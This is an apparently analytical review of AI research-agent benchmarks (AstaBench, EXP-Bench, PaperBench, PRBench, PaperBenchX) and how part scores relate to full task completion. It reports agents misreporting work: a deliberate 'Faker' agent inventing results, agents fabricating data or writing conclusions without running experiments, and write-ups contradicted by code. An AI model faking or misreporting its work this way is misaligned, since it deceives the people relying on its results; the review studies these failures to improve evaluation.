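ResearchBench doesn't test whether a model can choose a question or test its answer, which scientists also have to do. Each question comes from a successful paper, so somebody has already found that it was worth asking and could be answered. The model's answer is then judged by its agreement with that paper rather than by an experiment. *ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) covers more of the process, building up from a raw problem to a statistical test of the hypothesis.

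The background can also help a model a lot. Yang and Bing asked a model to write hypotheses that needed three inspirations, giving it only the question and a survey of earlier work. It got all three contributions right in 1.7% of attempts, and in 0.45% without the survey.

Liu and colleagues can reply that they define the task more narrowly, as getting from a question and a short survey to a hypothesis. Yang and Bing say explicitly that feedback from experiments belongs to a later stage, and that they haven't tested any new hypotheses in a laboratory. So the equation is only about $P(h\mid b)$, and the objection doesn't apply to it. But on this definition the three parts are at best sufficient for proposing a hypothesis, which is much less than "scientific discovery".

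### Perfect parts and imperfect parts

Even for this narrower task, a sufficient decomposition only guarantees that perfect parts give a perfect whole. This guarantee is weak, because "choose a title" and "do everything else" are also a sufficient decomposition of writing a paper. Someone reading benchmark scores needs to know how well a model does the whole task when it does each part well 80% of the time, and that can't be inferred from sufficiency.

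How much one part matters can also depend on mistakes in the others. Ranking matters because retrieval and composition produce many bad hypotheses. If both were perfect, they would produce only the right hypothesis, and there would be nothing to rank. So no fixed weight for ranking would suit every system.

Yang and Bing measured how much composition depends on its input. They replaced the true inspiration with similar papers, and GPT-4o scored the result out of 12, with up to 4 points each for the motivation, the mechanism and the method. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training on retrieval and composition.

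| Paper supplied | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True inspiration | 4.05 | 5.02 |
| Closest substitute | 2.72 | 3.37 |
| Middle substitute | 2.27 | 2.86 |
| Furthest substitute | 2.00 | 2.78 |

The trained model's score fell by a third with the closest substitutes and by 45% with the furthest, although its training had included substitutes to help it handle bad input. The furthest substitutes were still close to the original, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 (identical papers would score 1). A real search could easily return something worse. Stronger models might lose less, since they can fill in more of the missing idea themselves. GPT-5.4 scored 7.82 with the true inspiration, but Yang and Bing report the substitute test only for small models.

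Correct earlier steps also help. On hypotheses with three inspirations, a 32-billion-parameter model passed the third composition step 44% of the time when it was given the correct first two contributions and 33% when it wasn't. The pass mark was 8 out of 12.

Results for the same 32-billion-parameter model also allow a rough check of the product rule. Yang and Bing report how often the model picked the right inspiration from 15 papers, how often it composed one contribution correctly from the true inspiration, and how often it wrote the whole hypothesis correctly from the background alone. The fourth column shows the predicted success rate for the whole hypothesis, calculated by multiplying the first two rates over all the steps.

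| Inspirations needed | Retrieval, per step | Composition, per step | Product over all steps | Whole hypothesis in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.8% | 18.9% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 25.5% | 22.5% | 0.33% | 1.17% |
| 3 | 24.2% | 25.8% | 0.02% | 0.23% |

As the number of inspirations grows, the part scores barely change, but success on the whole task falls about 41-fold. The averages for retrieval and composition alone don't show this drop.

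But the product rule predicts an even steeper fall, and at three inspirations its prediction is more than nine times too low. One reason may be that a model doesn't need to pick out the exact cited paper to have the idea. This would fit Khandelwal and Pavlick's finding that models often reach an answer with no visible trace of the intermediate step. Another reason may be that some papers are easier than others, so successes tend to occur on the same papers. In a separate test on 500 papers with three inspirations, the model's one-attempt hypotheses matched any given contribution 15.4% of the time. If the matches were independent, a hypothesis would match all three contributions 0.4% of the time, but the actual rate was the 1.7% mentioned above.

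### Running the parts together

Writing a hypothesis in one attempt skips retrieval, so it isn't really a test of the three parts in sequence. Yang and colleagues came closer to such a test in 2024, using GPT-4o and 51 chemistry papers. In one test, they gave their system only the true inspirations. In another, it had to search 300 papers, keep the top 4%, and build hypotheses from those. Chemists graded the results from 0 to 5, where 3 means a hypothesis used two of the published key points correctly, and 4 or 5 means it used three or all of them.

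| Best grade from the chemists | True inspirations supplied | System finds its own |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 papers | 0 papers |
| 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 22 | 19 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 0 or 1 | 2 | 14 |

Given the true inspirations, the system reached a grade of 4 or 5 on 21 papers (41%). Retrieval on its own found 83.7% of the true inspirations at the same cut-off. Even if every paper had needed three inspirations, multiplying these rates would predict about 12 papers with a grade of 4 or 5, but the system reached those grades on only two papers on the whole task.

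The product rule therefore greatly overestimated success here. The most likely reason is that the full run mixed the correct papers with wrong ones, while the composition test left the wrong ones out. But the two runs also differed in other ways. The chemists saw up to four hypotheses per paper in the full run and two in the composition test, which should have favoured the full run. The full run also used three rounds of retrieval and composition by default, rather than one for each inspiration the paper needed.

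GPT-4o's own grades show almost none of this drop. Its average for the best hypothesis per paper was 4.06 with the true inspirations and 4.02 without them, while the chemists' averages were 3.39 and 2.06. I suspect much of the difference comes from picking the highest of many noisy grades, because a system that writes more hypotheses has more chances to get a high grade by luck.

Even this run didn't fully test ranking. The system used its own ratings to decide which drafts to develop, but GPT-4o chose the hypotheses for the chemists by comparing them with the published answer. A scientist working on an open question has no published answer and would have to rely on the ratings, which were close to useless for this purpose. On average, the hypotheses with the top match grade were 48.9% of the way down the ranked list, and those that used no true inspiration were 50.3% of the way down. Yang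 and colleagues point out that some of the latter may have been good ideas that nobody had published. Still, two papers out of 51 probably overstates how well the system would do on all three parts together.

Yang and Bing's newer test, on 200 cases from October 2025, combines the scores for retrieval and composition but doesn't run the two parts in sequence. Their retrieval model placed the true inspiration in the top 50 of 3,035 papers in 28% of cases. In 16% of all cases, the retrieval model succeeded and GPT-5.4 also scored at least 8 out of 12 on composition. GPT-5.4 received the true inspiration directly, so it never had to work out which of the 50 papers to use.

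## Research experiments scored by checklist: AstaBench and EXP-Bench

ResearchBench stops once a model has a hypothesis, which is about where two sets of tasks in AstaBench start. In these tasks, the agent receives a hypothesis about language models and has to build an experiment, run it, analyse the results and write them up. A language model grades the work against a checklist. Bragg and colleagues did their calculation about ten steps at 70% for these tasks.

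### How AstaBench makes and grades its tasks

Each set has 40 test tasks derived from heavily cited papers on language processing. For the easier set, a program repeatedly picked two of 288 papers at random and had a language model combine them into research ideas. Software then simplified, filtered and ranked the roughly 400 ideas, and people reviewed the best ones, fixing some and discarding those that couldn't be done. For the hard set, a different program looked for a research trend around each paper and proposed something that nobody had tried. People reviewed these ideas too, but the ideas weren't simplified.

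In one hard task, the agent has to test whether two ways of prompting a language model work better together. One method guides the model with complex worked reasoning, and the other finds a similar solved question for it to imitate. The agent must compare four conditions (neither method, each alone, and both) on questions that take several steps to answer, then run significance tests and calculate effect sizes and confidence intervals. Because the instructions are so detailed, the tasks only weakly test whether an agent can think of an idea or plan a study, as Bragg and colleagues acknowledge. The instructions also tell the agent to stop after a pilot with 50 evaluation questions until a human approves the full experiment. An accuracy measured on 50 questions is uncertain by up to about 14 percentage points either way, so even a perfect run could detect only a large effect.

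Each task has its own checklist, usually with 10 to 15 required items. A language model drafted the items and people checked them. Each item covers one piece of the work, such as downloading the right dataset, choosing the right baseline, or doing an ablation study (removing parts of a method to see what each contributes).

The agent hands in a write-up, its code, and output files such as datasets and results. For every item, the judge decides separately whether each of the three shows that the agent met the item, shows that it didn't, or gives no evidence. The item passes only if at least one of the three shows success and none contradicts it. The write-ups indicated success on 60% of items, but on 16% of all items the code or the output files contradicted them. A judge who read only the write-ups would therefore have given undeserved credit for more than a quarter of the claimed successes.

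A person checked 50 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 92%. In the mistakes that Bragg and colleagues describe, the judge passed work it should have failed, such as code that left out an important part of the experiment's idea. An 8% error rate may barely change an average score, but it can considerably change the full completion rate. If the judge wrongly failed 8% of good items, an agent that did everything right on a 12-item task would get a perfect score only 37% of the time. Wrongly passing items instead counts nearly complete tasks as fully complete.

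### The 2025 results

Bragg and colleagues report full completion rates for three agents. Asta Panda writes a plan and carries it out step by step, and Asta CodeScientist builds experiments partly from ready-made blocks of code. The third, Faker, skips the research and prompts GPT-4.1 to invent a write-up, code and output files that look like those of a successful study.

| Agent | Average score, easier set | All items met, easier set | Average score, hard set | All items met, hard set |
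|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Panda (Claude Sonnet 4) | 70.5% | 0% | 68.2% | 3% |
| Asta CodeScientist (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 65.3% | 5% | 64.5% | 3% |
| Faker (GPT-4.1) | 39.2% | 0% | 25.4% | 0% |

Each set has 40 tasks, so 5% is two tasks and 3% is one. The 5% maximum that Bragg and colleagues quote in their discussion is therefore two tasks from the easier set, and no agent in the table completed more than one hard task. On the easier set, the agent with the higher average completed fewer tasks, but a difference of two tasks is too small to rank the agents.

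Faker earned an average of 39% on the easier set without running anything, while a simple agent that used GPT-5 and could run real experiments earned 30%. Partial scores can therefore be misleading. Faker completed no tasks, but that is only weak evidence that full completion is harder to fake. If the items were independent, an agent that meets 39% of them would complete a ten-item task about once in 10,000 attempts.

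### Qiushi Engine in 2026

*Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher score on the hard set. The Zhejiang University team that developed the agent ran it with a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent met 416 of the 507 required items (82.1%) and met every item on four of the 40 tasks (10%). The developers did the analysis themselves, but they used AstaBench's official scoring program, and the official leaderboard lists the result.

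On 4 September 2026, Qiushi Engine was first on that leaderboard with 81.6%. This is the average of the 40 task scores; pooling all the items gives 82.1%. An agent from the Allen Institute for AI, which created AstaBench, came next, scoring 65.5% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 62.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Li and colleagues describe their 10% as about 3.3 times the 3% from 2025. These figures correspond to four tasks and one task, so the difference could easily be chance. The grading may also have differed. By September 2026, Asta Panda's leaderboard score was 56.5% and CodeScientist's was 55.8%, both well below their scores in the 2025 paper. According to Li and colleagues, every entry was judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than that paper. A stricter judge may explain the drop, though this explanation appears in neither source.

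Qiushi Engine also worked under different conditions. It had its own tools and computing environment, it spent an average of 9.7 hours on each task, and its developers chose its operating mode for each one. Its lead therefore can't be credited to the model alone or to any one part of the software.

### Testing the product rule on 40 checklists

The hard tasks have between 8 and 17 required items, with an average of 12.7. At a pass rate of 82.1%, the product rule predicts that the agent meets every item on

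$$0.821^{12.7}\approx 8\%$$

of tasks, or about three out of 40. Doing the calculation separately for each task, with the actual length of its checklist, gives 3.5 tasks. The agent completed four.

The match with the product rule is only weak evidence that the items pass or fail independently, because the agent completed just four of the 40 tasks. The 95% interval for the true completion rate runs from roughly 3% to 24%. Suppose the agent met 90% of the items on the easier half of the tasks and 74% on the harder half. The average would still be 82%, but the agent would complete about 14% of tasks, nearly twice what the rule predicts. Four completions out of 40 would be unsurprising in that case too.

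Counting the items missed on each task makes better use of the data. If items tended to be missed together, more tasks would have no misses, and more would have many, than if misses were independent.

| Items missed | Tasks observed | Tasks expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 11 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 12 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 5 or more | 3 | 2.7 |

The two columns are close. The misses are slightly more spread out than independence predicts, but chance would produce a spread at least this large about one time in five. So the items don't seem to be strongly correlated, although 40 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation like the one in the example.

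The expected column also assumes that every item is equally hard. If some kinds of item are much harder than others, independent misses would be spread more evenly across tasks than the column suggests, so items in the same task could have some tendency to fail together despite the close match.

The 2025 agents fit the rule about as well as can be expected with such small numbers. Based on the same checklist lengths and the agents' average scores on the hard set, the rule predicts 0.4 completed tasks for Asta Panda and 0.2 for CodeScientist, and each agent completed one.

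In Wan and colleagues' chains of 20 subtasks, the same rule was 33 points too low. It may do better here because many checklist items are separate extras, such as another metric or a repeat of the experiment, and an agent can miss one and still do the others. But this isn't quite a forecast, because the 82.1% comes from the same 40 runs as the four completions, and anyone with those runs can count the completed tasks. The rule would be more useful if a pass rate from one set of tasks predicted full completion on another, but nobody has tested that here.

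### What the agent missed

Qiushi Engine usually managed to get the data, code the main method and compute the main results. It was weaker on the checks that show whether a result can be trusted. On 16 of the 40 tasks, it left out a repeated run, a significance test or a similar check. It left out a core component of the method on 11 tasks, a named metric on ten, an ablation or sensitivity analysis on eight, and a specified model on three. Some tasks fall into several of these groups. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks themselves, and at least two more tasks lacked repeated runs but were counted only in other groups.

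The agent often left out repeated runs and ablations. Li and colleagues think this is because they come late in a study, after the main experiment has used most of the budget. But 37 of the 40 runs ended normally, without reaching their step limit, and runs that used more steps or more text didn't score higher. The agent may more often have stopped because it treated the work as finished. In the lowest-scoring run, it stopped after 13 steps, and the judge gave it no credit for measuring accuracy or for any statistical test.

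Some failed checklist items had a common cause. One task required the agent to extract medication details from clinical text with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, but neither model was available. The agent failed the two items for using those models, and also the items for repeated runs, significance tests, a meta-analysis and a comparison of model sizes. It scored 7 out of 13, though the lack of access to the models seems to explain all six failures. In another task, the agent couldn't obtain a dataset, and also missed the significance testing and cross-validation that would have relied on it.

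Li and colleagues suggest that the medication run might have scored close to 100% with the right models. They didn't repeat the run with those models, so this is a guess, and the agent might have failed some of the later items anyway. Failures this widespread also seem to have been rare. Only two tasks had six misses, the medication run and the run that stopped after 13 steps, and no missing resource explains the second.

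### EXP-Bench

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is older but has more tasks, and it reports how often two parts succeeded together. It divides 461 tasks from 51 machine-learning papers into 12,737 gradable pieces, about 28 per task. The agent received a research question, an outline of the method, and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It had up to 40 minutes to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't show what agents can do now.

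OpenAI's o3-mini graded the design, the implementation and the conclusion, and a separate program tested whether the code ran. Multiplying the implementation and execution scores predicts how often the agent wrote suitable code that also ran.

| Agent and model | Implementation | Execution | Product | Both, observed | Runs executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.0% | 33.2% | 11.6% | 14.9% | 235 |
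| OpenHands, o3-mini | 20.3% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 420 |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.2% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 237 |
| OpenHands, Amazon Nova Pro | 19.5% | 26.8% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 56 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek R1 | 10.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 140 |
| IterativeAgent, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.6% | 25.2% | 5.2% | 5.4% | 111 |
| IterativeAgent, Amazon Nova Pro | 10.0% | 18.1% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 215 |

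The product is almost exactly right for o3-mini and about three points too low for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Nova Pro, it predicts about three successes in the 56 OpenHands runs and four in the 215 IterativeAgent runs, but none of those runs succeeded.

These comparisons are much less informative than they look. The implementation score is the average proportion of required components that the agent got right, so a score of 35% doesn't show how often the code was complete. Nova Pro may have written some components on many tasks but rarely all of them, which would explain why its product was too high. The match for o3-mini could then be a coincidence.

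The scores also come from different sets of runs. Kon and colleagues executed the code for only some runs because it took a long time, and they skipped runs in which the agent had cheated or used fake data. On reinforcement-learning tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the design, implementation and conclusion all right 2.0% of the time, but got all three right and also produced working code 3.0% of the time. The second rate couldn't be higher if both covered the same runs. Most likely, each rate counts one successful run, but the second is calculated from a smaller total.

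o3-mini had the highest success rate on complete experiments, at 0.5%, or two of the 420 executed runs. These counts are too small to show whether failures on the four parts are independent.

Part scores in EXP-Bench could also be high for the wrong reasons. o3-mini reached the right conclusion on 21.0% of tasks, but its code ran in only 15.0% of the runs tested. Kon and colleagues observed that OpenHands agents often wrote plausible answers without running the experiment, and that code could run without doing what the task required. They recommend counting a conclusion only if the design is also right, and counting working code only if it implements the right experiment.

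### Is meeting every item the right standard?

Under a full completion rate, a run fails if it misses any required item. According to Li and colleagues, the people who checked the AstaBench checklists made sure each item was necessary for a valid test of the hypothesis. If they succeeded, a run that misses one item isn't a valid study, and 10% is the right figure for Qiushi Engine.

The eight tasks with exactly one missed item make this hard to accept. In one, the agent didn't compare its new system with the standard one, which is a serious gap because nobody can tell whether the new system is an improvement. But in another, the agent only failed to measure computing costs, which needn't affect its findings about accuracy. Two runs lacked only repeated experiments, so their findings are less certain but could still be right. A missed ablation is often similar, since a method can work even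 if nobody knows which part of it helps.

Allowing one missed item per task would raise Qiushi Engine's completion rate from 10% to 30%, and allowing two would raise it to 58%. Excusing only missing repeated runs would raise it to 15%. The completion rate therefore depends far more on the standard chosen than on whether the agent is Qiushi Engine or one of the 2025 agents.

The full completion rate also depends on the length of the checklist. If an agent passed each item 82% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 21% of tasks with 8 items but only 3% of tasks with 17. Dividing the same work into more items can therefore make full completion look rarer, unless the new items pass and fail together, so full completion rates from benchmarks with different checklists aren't directly comparable.

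Giving items different weights, as some benchmarks for reproducing papers do, doesn't solve this, because enough minor items can still make up for a missing baseline. A better rule would be to require only the items whose omission would invalidate the finding, and to choose them in advance. AstaBench partly does this by separating required items from optional ones, but its required list still includes work that merely strengthens a study.

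An agent can fail an item even when its work is correct. One task description implied that FactCC, a tool for checking summaries, extracts individual facts from a text, when it actually classifies whether a sentence is consistent with a document. According to the developers, the agent noticed the mistake and built the correct kind of tool, but the judge failed the item, probably because the result didn't match the description.

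The standard can also be too lenient. One of Qiushi Engine's four perfect scores was for a study of whether choosing common-sense knowledge dynamically helps a model recognise emotions in dialogue. The agent met all 12 items, including the significance tests, but the dynamic model's F1 score never exceeded 0.066 out of 1 across repeated runs. The agent reported this as a genuine sensitivity to random starting conditions. A model that performs this badly is poor evidence on whether dynamic selection helps, but no required item covered this problem.

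Li and colleagues propose that future versions of their agent use the checklist as a guide while they work. This would probably raise both the partial score and the full completion rate, but it would make the scores less informative about new research, where the agent has to work out for itself what a sound study needs.

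## Reproducing published papers: PaperBench, PRBench and PaperBenchX

AstaBench counts every required item equally, but benchmarks in which an agent must reproduce a published paper often weight their requirements by importance. Reproduction also has a clearer target than new research, because the result the agent should get is already in the paper.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. For each paper, the agent had to write all the code itself, without looking at the original code, and submit a script that would rerun the experiments. The researchers ran the script on a fresh machine, and an AI judge graded the submission against a tree of weighted requirements.

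### How a requirement tree produces one number

The top of the tree is the whole task, reproducing the paper's core contributions. Each level below splits the requirements above it into more specific ones, until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. These smallest requirements are the leaves. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total, ranging from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for another.

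The judge gives each leaf a 1 or a 0. The score of any requirement $v$ higher up is the weighted average of the scores of its children $c$:

$$s_v=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,s_c}{\sum_c w_c}.$$

Repeating this up to the top gives the whole submission one score, which is a weighted sum of the leaf scores. A leaf's weight in that sum is its share of the weight among its siblings, multiplied by its parent's share among the parent's siblings, and so on up the tree.

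Two research engineers drafted each tree, and one of the paper's own authors checked it. People set the weights by hand, based on how important each requirement is compared with its siblings, not how hard it is to meet. The weights stop long lists of similar items from dominating the score. In the tree for a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves cover whether particular runs took place, and only 22 cover the results. If every leaf had equal weight, those 22 would make up about 1% of the score. But the weights are still a matter of judgement, and Starace and colleagues say many other versions of their trees would be no less valid.

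Each leaf tests whether the code looks correct, whether a particular experiment ran, or whether a result matches the paper. Starace and colleagues point out that the result leaves would be enough on their own, since matching the results replicates the paper by definition. They added the other two types to give partial credit, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

### Scoring 80% with the wrong result

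Suppose a paper's main claim is that a new training method makes fewer errors than the standard one. A small tree for it might look like this.

| Branch and its weight | Leaf and its weight | Share of total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code (4) | New method (3) | 30% | Pass |
| | Standard method (1) | 10% | Pass |
| Run the experiments (3) | Train both methods (2) | 20% | Pass |
| | Record the errors (1) | 10% | Pass |
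| Match the results (3) | Error rate of the standard method (1) | 10% | Pass |
| | New method makes fewer errors (2) | 20% | Fail |

The agent's code for the new method divides by the wrong constant, and the judge misses the error when it reads the code. All the code runs, and the submission scores 80% even though the new method does worse than the standard one, the opposite of the paper's result.

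If the judge had spotted the wrong constant, the score would have been 50%. The result would have been just as wrong, so the 30-point difference depends only on whether the judge found the cause.

A heavier weight on the final result would lower the score, but the other leaves would still earn credit. Giving a stage credit only when all earlier stages have passed, as HEPTAPOD does, would not help either, because the failure the judge detects is in the last stage and would still remove only that stage's 20 points. To rule out a high score with the wrong central result, the scoring has to make getting that result right a condition of success.

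### What PaperBench found

The scores for each type of leaf show where the points came from in 2025.

| | Code | Experiments run | Results matched | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1, prompted to work in small steps | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Best human attempts, three papers only | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

Nearly all the agents' points came from code. Judging from the averages, code leaves made up somewhat more than half of the total weight, so an agent could get a respectable score while reproducing almost nothing. The agents' scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes out of an allowed 12 hours, which suggests that few of them attempted the full experiments.

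The human scores help show how hard the task was. They come from people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning, and each is the best of three attempts after 48 hours of work. Even these attempts matched only 8.9% of the results, probably in part because time was short, so a low score on results doesn't show that somebody lacks the skills.

The judge was also least reliable on code leaves, where the agents earned their points. Starace and colleagues compared it with human graders using the F1 score, which penalizes both wrongly passed and wrongly failed leaves and is 1 for a perfect judge. The judge scored 0.72 on code leaves and 0.94 on result leaves.

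PaperBench Code-Dev, a much cheaper version of the benchmark, grades the code leaves and never runs the code. For o1, scores on this version correlated at only 0.48 with the full benchmark, even though code makes up so much of the full score. Starace and colleagues therefore recommend it only as a rough first indication, but later research has relied on it. *What Makes AI Research Replicable* (2025), for example, tested its method on a small subset of Code-Dev, so its scores don't measure whether the code would have produced the papers' results.

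### PRBench: thirty physics papers and no complete reproduction

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) bases most of its score on the results. Its 30 tasks come from physics papers in 11 subfields, and experts at Peking University first reproduced each paper to make sure it was possible. The agent reads the paper, writes the simulation and submits the data it produces, which a grading agent compares with the experts' data. The data count for 60% of the overall score, the code for 30%, and method and completeness for 5% each. The method score measures whether the agent identified the right formulas and algorithms, and the completeness score measures whether it submitted everything the task required. Each agent tried each task three times.

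| Agent | Method | Code | Data | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.0% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 92.0% | 34.0% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.0% | 36.0% | 16.0% | 90.0% | 28.5% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.5 | 61.9% | 22.0% | 11.4% | 80.6% | 20.6% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.2% | 19.3% | 8.9% | 84.2% | 18.5% |
| OpenCode, Minimax 2.7 | 55.6% | 16.3% | 10.0% | 86.0% | 18.0% |
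| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 50.5% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 67.0% | 17.9% |

Method and completeness have only a tenth of the weight, but they accounted for a quarter of the best agent's points and 40% of DeepSeek's. When scores on the hard components are low, the easy ones make up a large part of the total even if their weights are small.

Qiu and colleagues count a run as a success only if all four scores are above 90%. No agent managed this on any task. With 30 tasks, the true success rate on similar papers could still be as high as about 10%, but judging by the data scores, most runs weren't close.

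In one task, the agent had to calculate a susceptibility, which measures how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. The structure of the code was right, but one term lacked a factor of $i$, the square root of −1. This made every entry in the array come out as "not a number", the value that software returns when a calculation has no valid answer, so the agent couldn't reproduce the figure. A grader checking the code step by step might have found one small mistake among many correct steps.

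Other failures were harder to see. In a task on shaping laser pulses, the agent left out a step that puts the data in the right order, which moved the pulse by 500 femtoseconds and left almost nothing in the time window of interest. In a nuclear physics task, it solved a simplified equation that gave reasonable overall binding energies, but single-particle energies were off by 6 to 14 MeV, against a tolerance of 0.5 MeV. The code often ran without an error message, and Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never worked backwards from a strange result to its cause.

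Some agents made up data. In a simulation of interacting quantum particles, one agent wrote what looked like a complete program but made its figures from decay curves with constants it had typed in. Some of the resulting data were wrong by orders of magnitude. An agent like this can still earn points for describing the method and submitting all the files.

### PaperBenchX: rerunning the work before scoring it

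*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 93 papers from 12 research areas, including antennas, photonics, chemistry, biology and robotics. Each task covers one key experiment rather than the whole paper. The agent receives the paper, a description of what to deliver, and the software that researchers in that field use. It has 4 to 72 hours, usually about 7.

Experts wrote 3,168 criteria for these tasks, with a median of 38 per task. They built a working solution to each task and ran it under the same conditions as the agents' submissions. Two other experts then reviewed each task. A missing file or an impossible time limit therefore can't explain an agent's failure, though an expert's idea of a valid method could still be too narrow.

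When the agent finishes, the evaluators delete all its output, restore only the package it handed in, and run that package without internet access. They score only what this rerun produces. This stops an agent from earning credit for old files or for claims in its report, although data hard-coded in the package could still earn credit if the checks miss it.

Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and gets a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The weights within a task add up to 1, so an agent's total for the task is

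$$R=\sum_i w_i s_i.$$

The partial score is the average of $R$ over the 93 tasks. The full rate is the share of tasks with $R$ above 0.9. Wu and colleagues also sort the criteria into modelling (setting up the right physical or statistical model), execution (running it properly to completion) and validation (analysing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim).

| Model | Partial score | Full rate | Tasks fully reproduced | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
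|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.08% | 13.98% | 13 | 72.72% | 69.35% | 52.76% |
| Fable 5.1 | 58.17% | 12.90% | 12 | 71.00% | 69.92% | 51.06% |
| Fable 5 | 57.96% | 11.83% | 11 | 72.13% | 68.99% | 50.39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.07% | 9.68% | 9 | 69.85% | 71.23% | 45.29% |
| Opus 5 | 52.52% | 7.53% | 7 | 66.99% | 67.16% | 47.76% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.24% | 7.53% | 7 | 62.40% | 60.70% | 42.32% |
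| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.76% | 5.38% | 5 | 64.41% | 61.02% | 41.65% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.47% | 7.53% | 7 | 59.87% | 57.51% | 41.13% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.78% | 7.53% | 7 | 51.11% | 51.85% | 37.06% |
| HY3 | 27.53% | 2.15% | 2 | 36.83% | 40.59% | 19.67% |
| Average | 49.26% | 8.60% | 8 | 62.73% | 61.83% | 42.91% |

The average configuration earned about half the points but fully reproduced only one paper in twelve. All the full reproductions came from a group of 22 papers, and none of the ten configurations fully reproduced any of the other 71. If each configuration's successes had fallen on papers at random, only about 38 would have gone without a full reproduction. Several models therefore succeeded on some of the same papers, so the rate of full reproduction depends heavily on which papers the benchmark includes. Average partial scores also varied by field, from 34% for radio-frequency filters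 to 84% for computational materials science, which has only four tasks.

### How early stages make up for poor validation

The agents lost most of their points in validation, where they averaged about 19 points less than in modelling and execution. The overall score is a weighted sum, so credit for setting up and running the simulation partly offsets the points lost in validation, and the overall average is six points higher than the validation average.

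The averages suggest that validation carries roughly two-thirds of the weight, although this varies between tasks. At that weight, an agent that does everything else perfectly would score 80% overall with only 70% on validation, and would count as having fully reproduced the paper with a validation score just above 85%. So even when a benchmark gives most of its weight to the end of the task, high scores on the other parts can partly make up for a lower score at the end.

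On a task to design a coupler that carries light between an optical fibre and a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution but 41.9% for validation, because one of its coupling values was far too low. Kimi K3 had the highest modelling score on the same task, 83.6%, but part of its output was "not a number", as in the susceptibility task. On an antenna task, Astra scored 43.5% and Opus 5 41.3%. Both models ran real simulations and matched several secondary measurements, but neither antenna met the paper's central target for how well its ports accept a signal.

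Attempts that did well on the first two stages, modelling and execution, were more likely to succeed, but about five in six still failed. Of the 930 attempts, 304 scored at least 80% on both stages, and 53 of these (17%) were full reproductions. Of the other 626 attempts, 27 (4%) were full reproductions.

Those 27 attempts also show a weakness in the definition of full reproduction. They make up a third of the 80 full reproductions, and each scored above 90% overall despite scoring below 80% on modelling or execution. PRBench requires every component to be above 90%. Under that rule, all 27 would have failed, and the average full-reproduction rate would have been at most 5.7%.

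The 0.9 threshold applies to a weighted sum, so it can't guarantee that the central result is right. On a task with 38 equally weighted criteria, an agent could fail any three and still pass. Whether this matters depends on whether the criteria for the central claim together make up at least 10% of the weight. Requiring an agent to meet all of those criteria would be safer than setting a threshold on the total.

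### Do the two scores rank models the same way?

Partial score largely predicts full rate across these ten configurations. The same four come first on both measures, in the same order, and HY3 comes last on both. The two scores correlate at about 0.90, or 0.84 without HY3.

In the middle of the ranking, Opus 5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 each fully reproduced seven papers, but their partial scores ranged from 41% to 53%. Qwen3.8-Max ranked seventh by partial score and ninth by full reproduction rate. This change in order depends on a difference of two papers, so it is weak evidence that the two measures disagree.

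Luck may affect both columns, because each configuration had one scored attempt per task and scores can vary widely between attempts. On one paper in PaperBench, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts.

The table also doesn't compare models alone, because the two GPT models used OpenAI's Codex software and the rest used Claude Code. Opus 5 did the 11 tasks that Fable 5.1 refused and the 13 that Fable 5 refused, so the scores for both Fable models are partly scores for Opus 5.

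### Who did the grading

In PaperBenchX, GPT-5.6 Sol judged every criterion that needed scientific interpretation, while ordinary software checked things like units and numerical tolerances. The model therefore graded its own work, as well as that of another OpenAI model, which came first. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked fourth on both scores, which shows no obvious favouritism but can't rule it out. Wu and colleagues tested the grading with deliberately faulty submissions, but they don't report how often human experts agreed with the judge on the agents' real work.

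A consistent bias in the judge might change the full rate a lot without changing the ranking, since a few wrong decisions can move a task above or below 0.9. Checking the judge on submissions that scored between, say, 85% and 95% would take little effort and show whether this happens.

One company, UniPat AI, designed the tasks, ran the agents and graded them. All six core contributors work there, and the three advisers are at Peking University. None of the tested models belongs to UniPat, so it had no model of its own to promote. But outsiders can inspect only 12 of the 93 tasks, and three of those need commercial software that isn't part of the release. Keeping the rest private helps prevent future models from training on them, but it also makes the main results hard to check.

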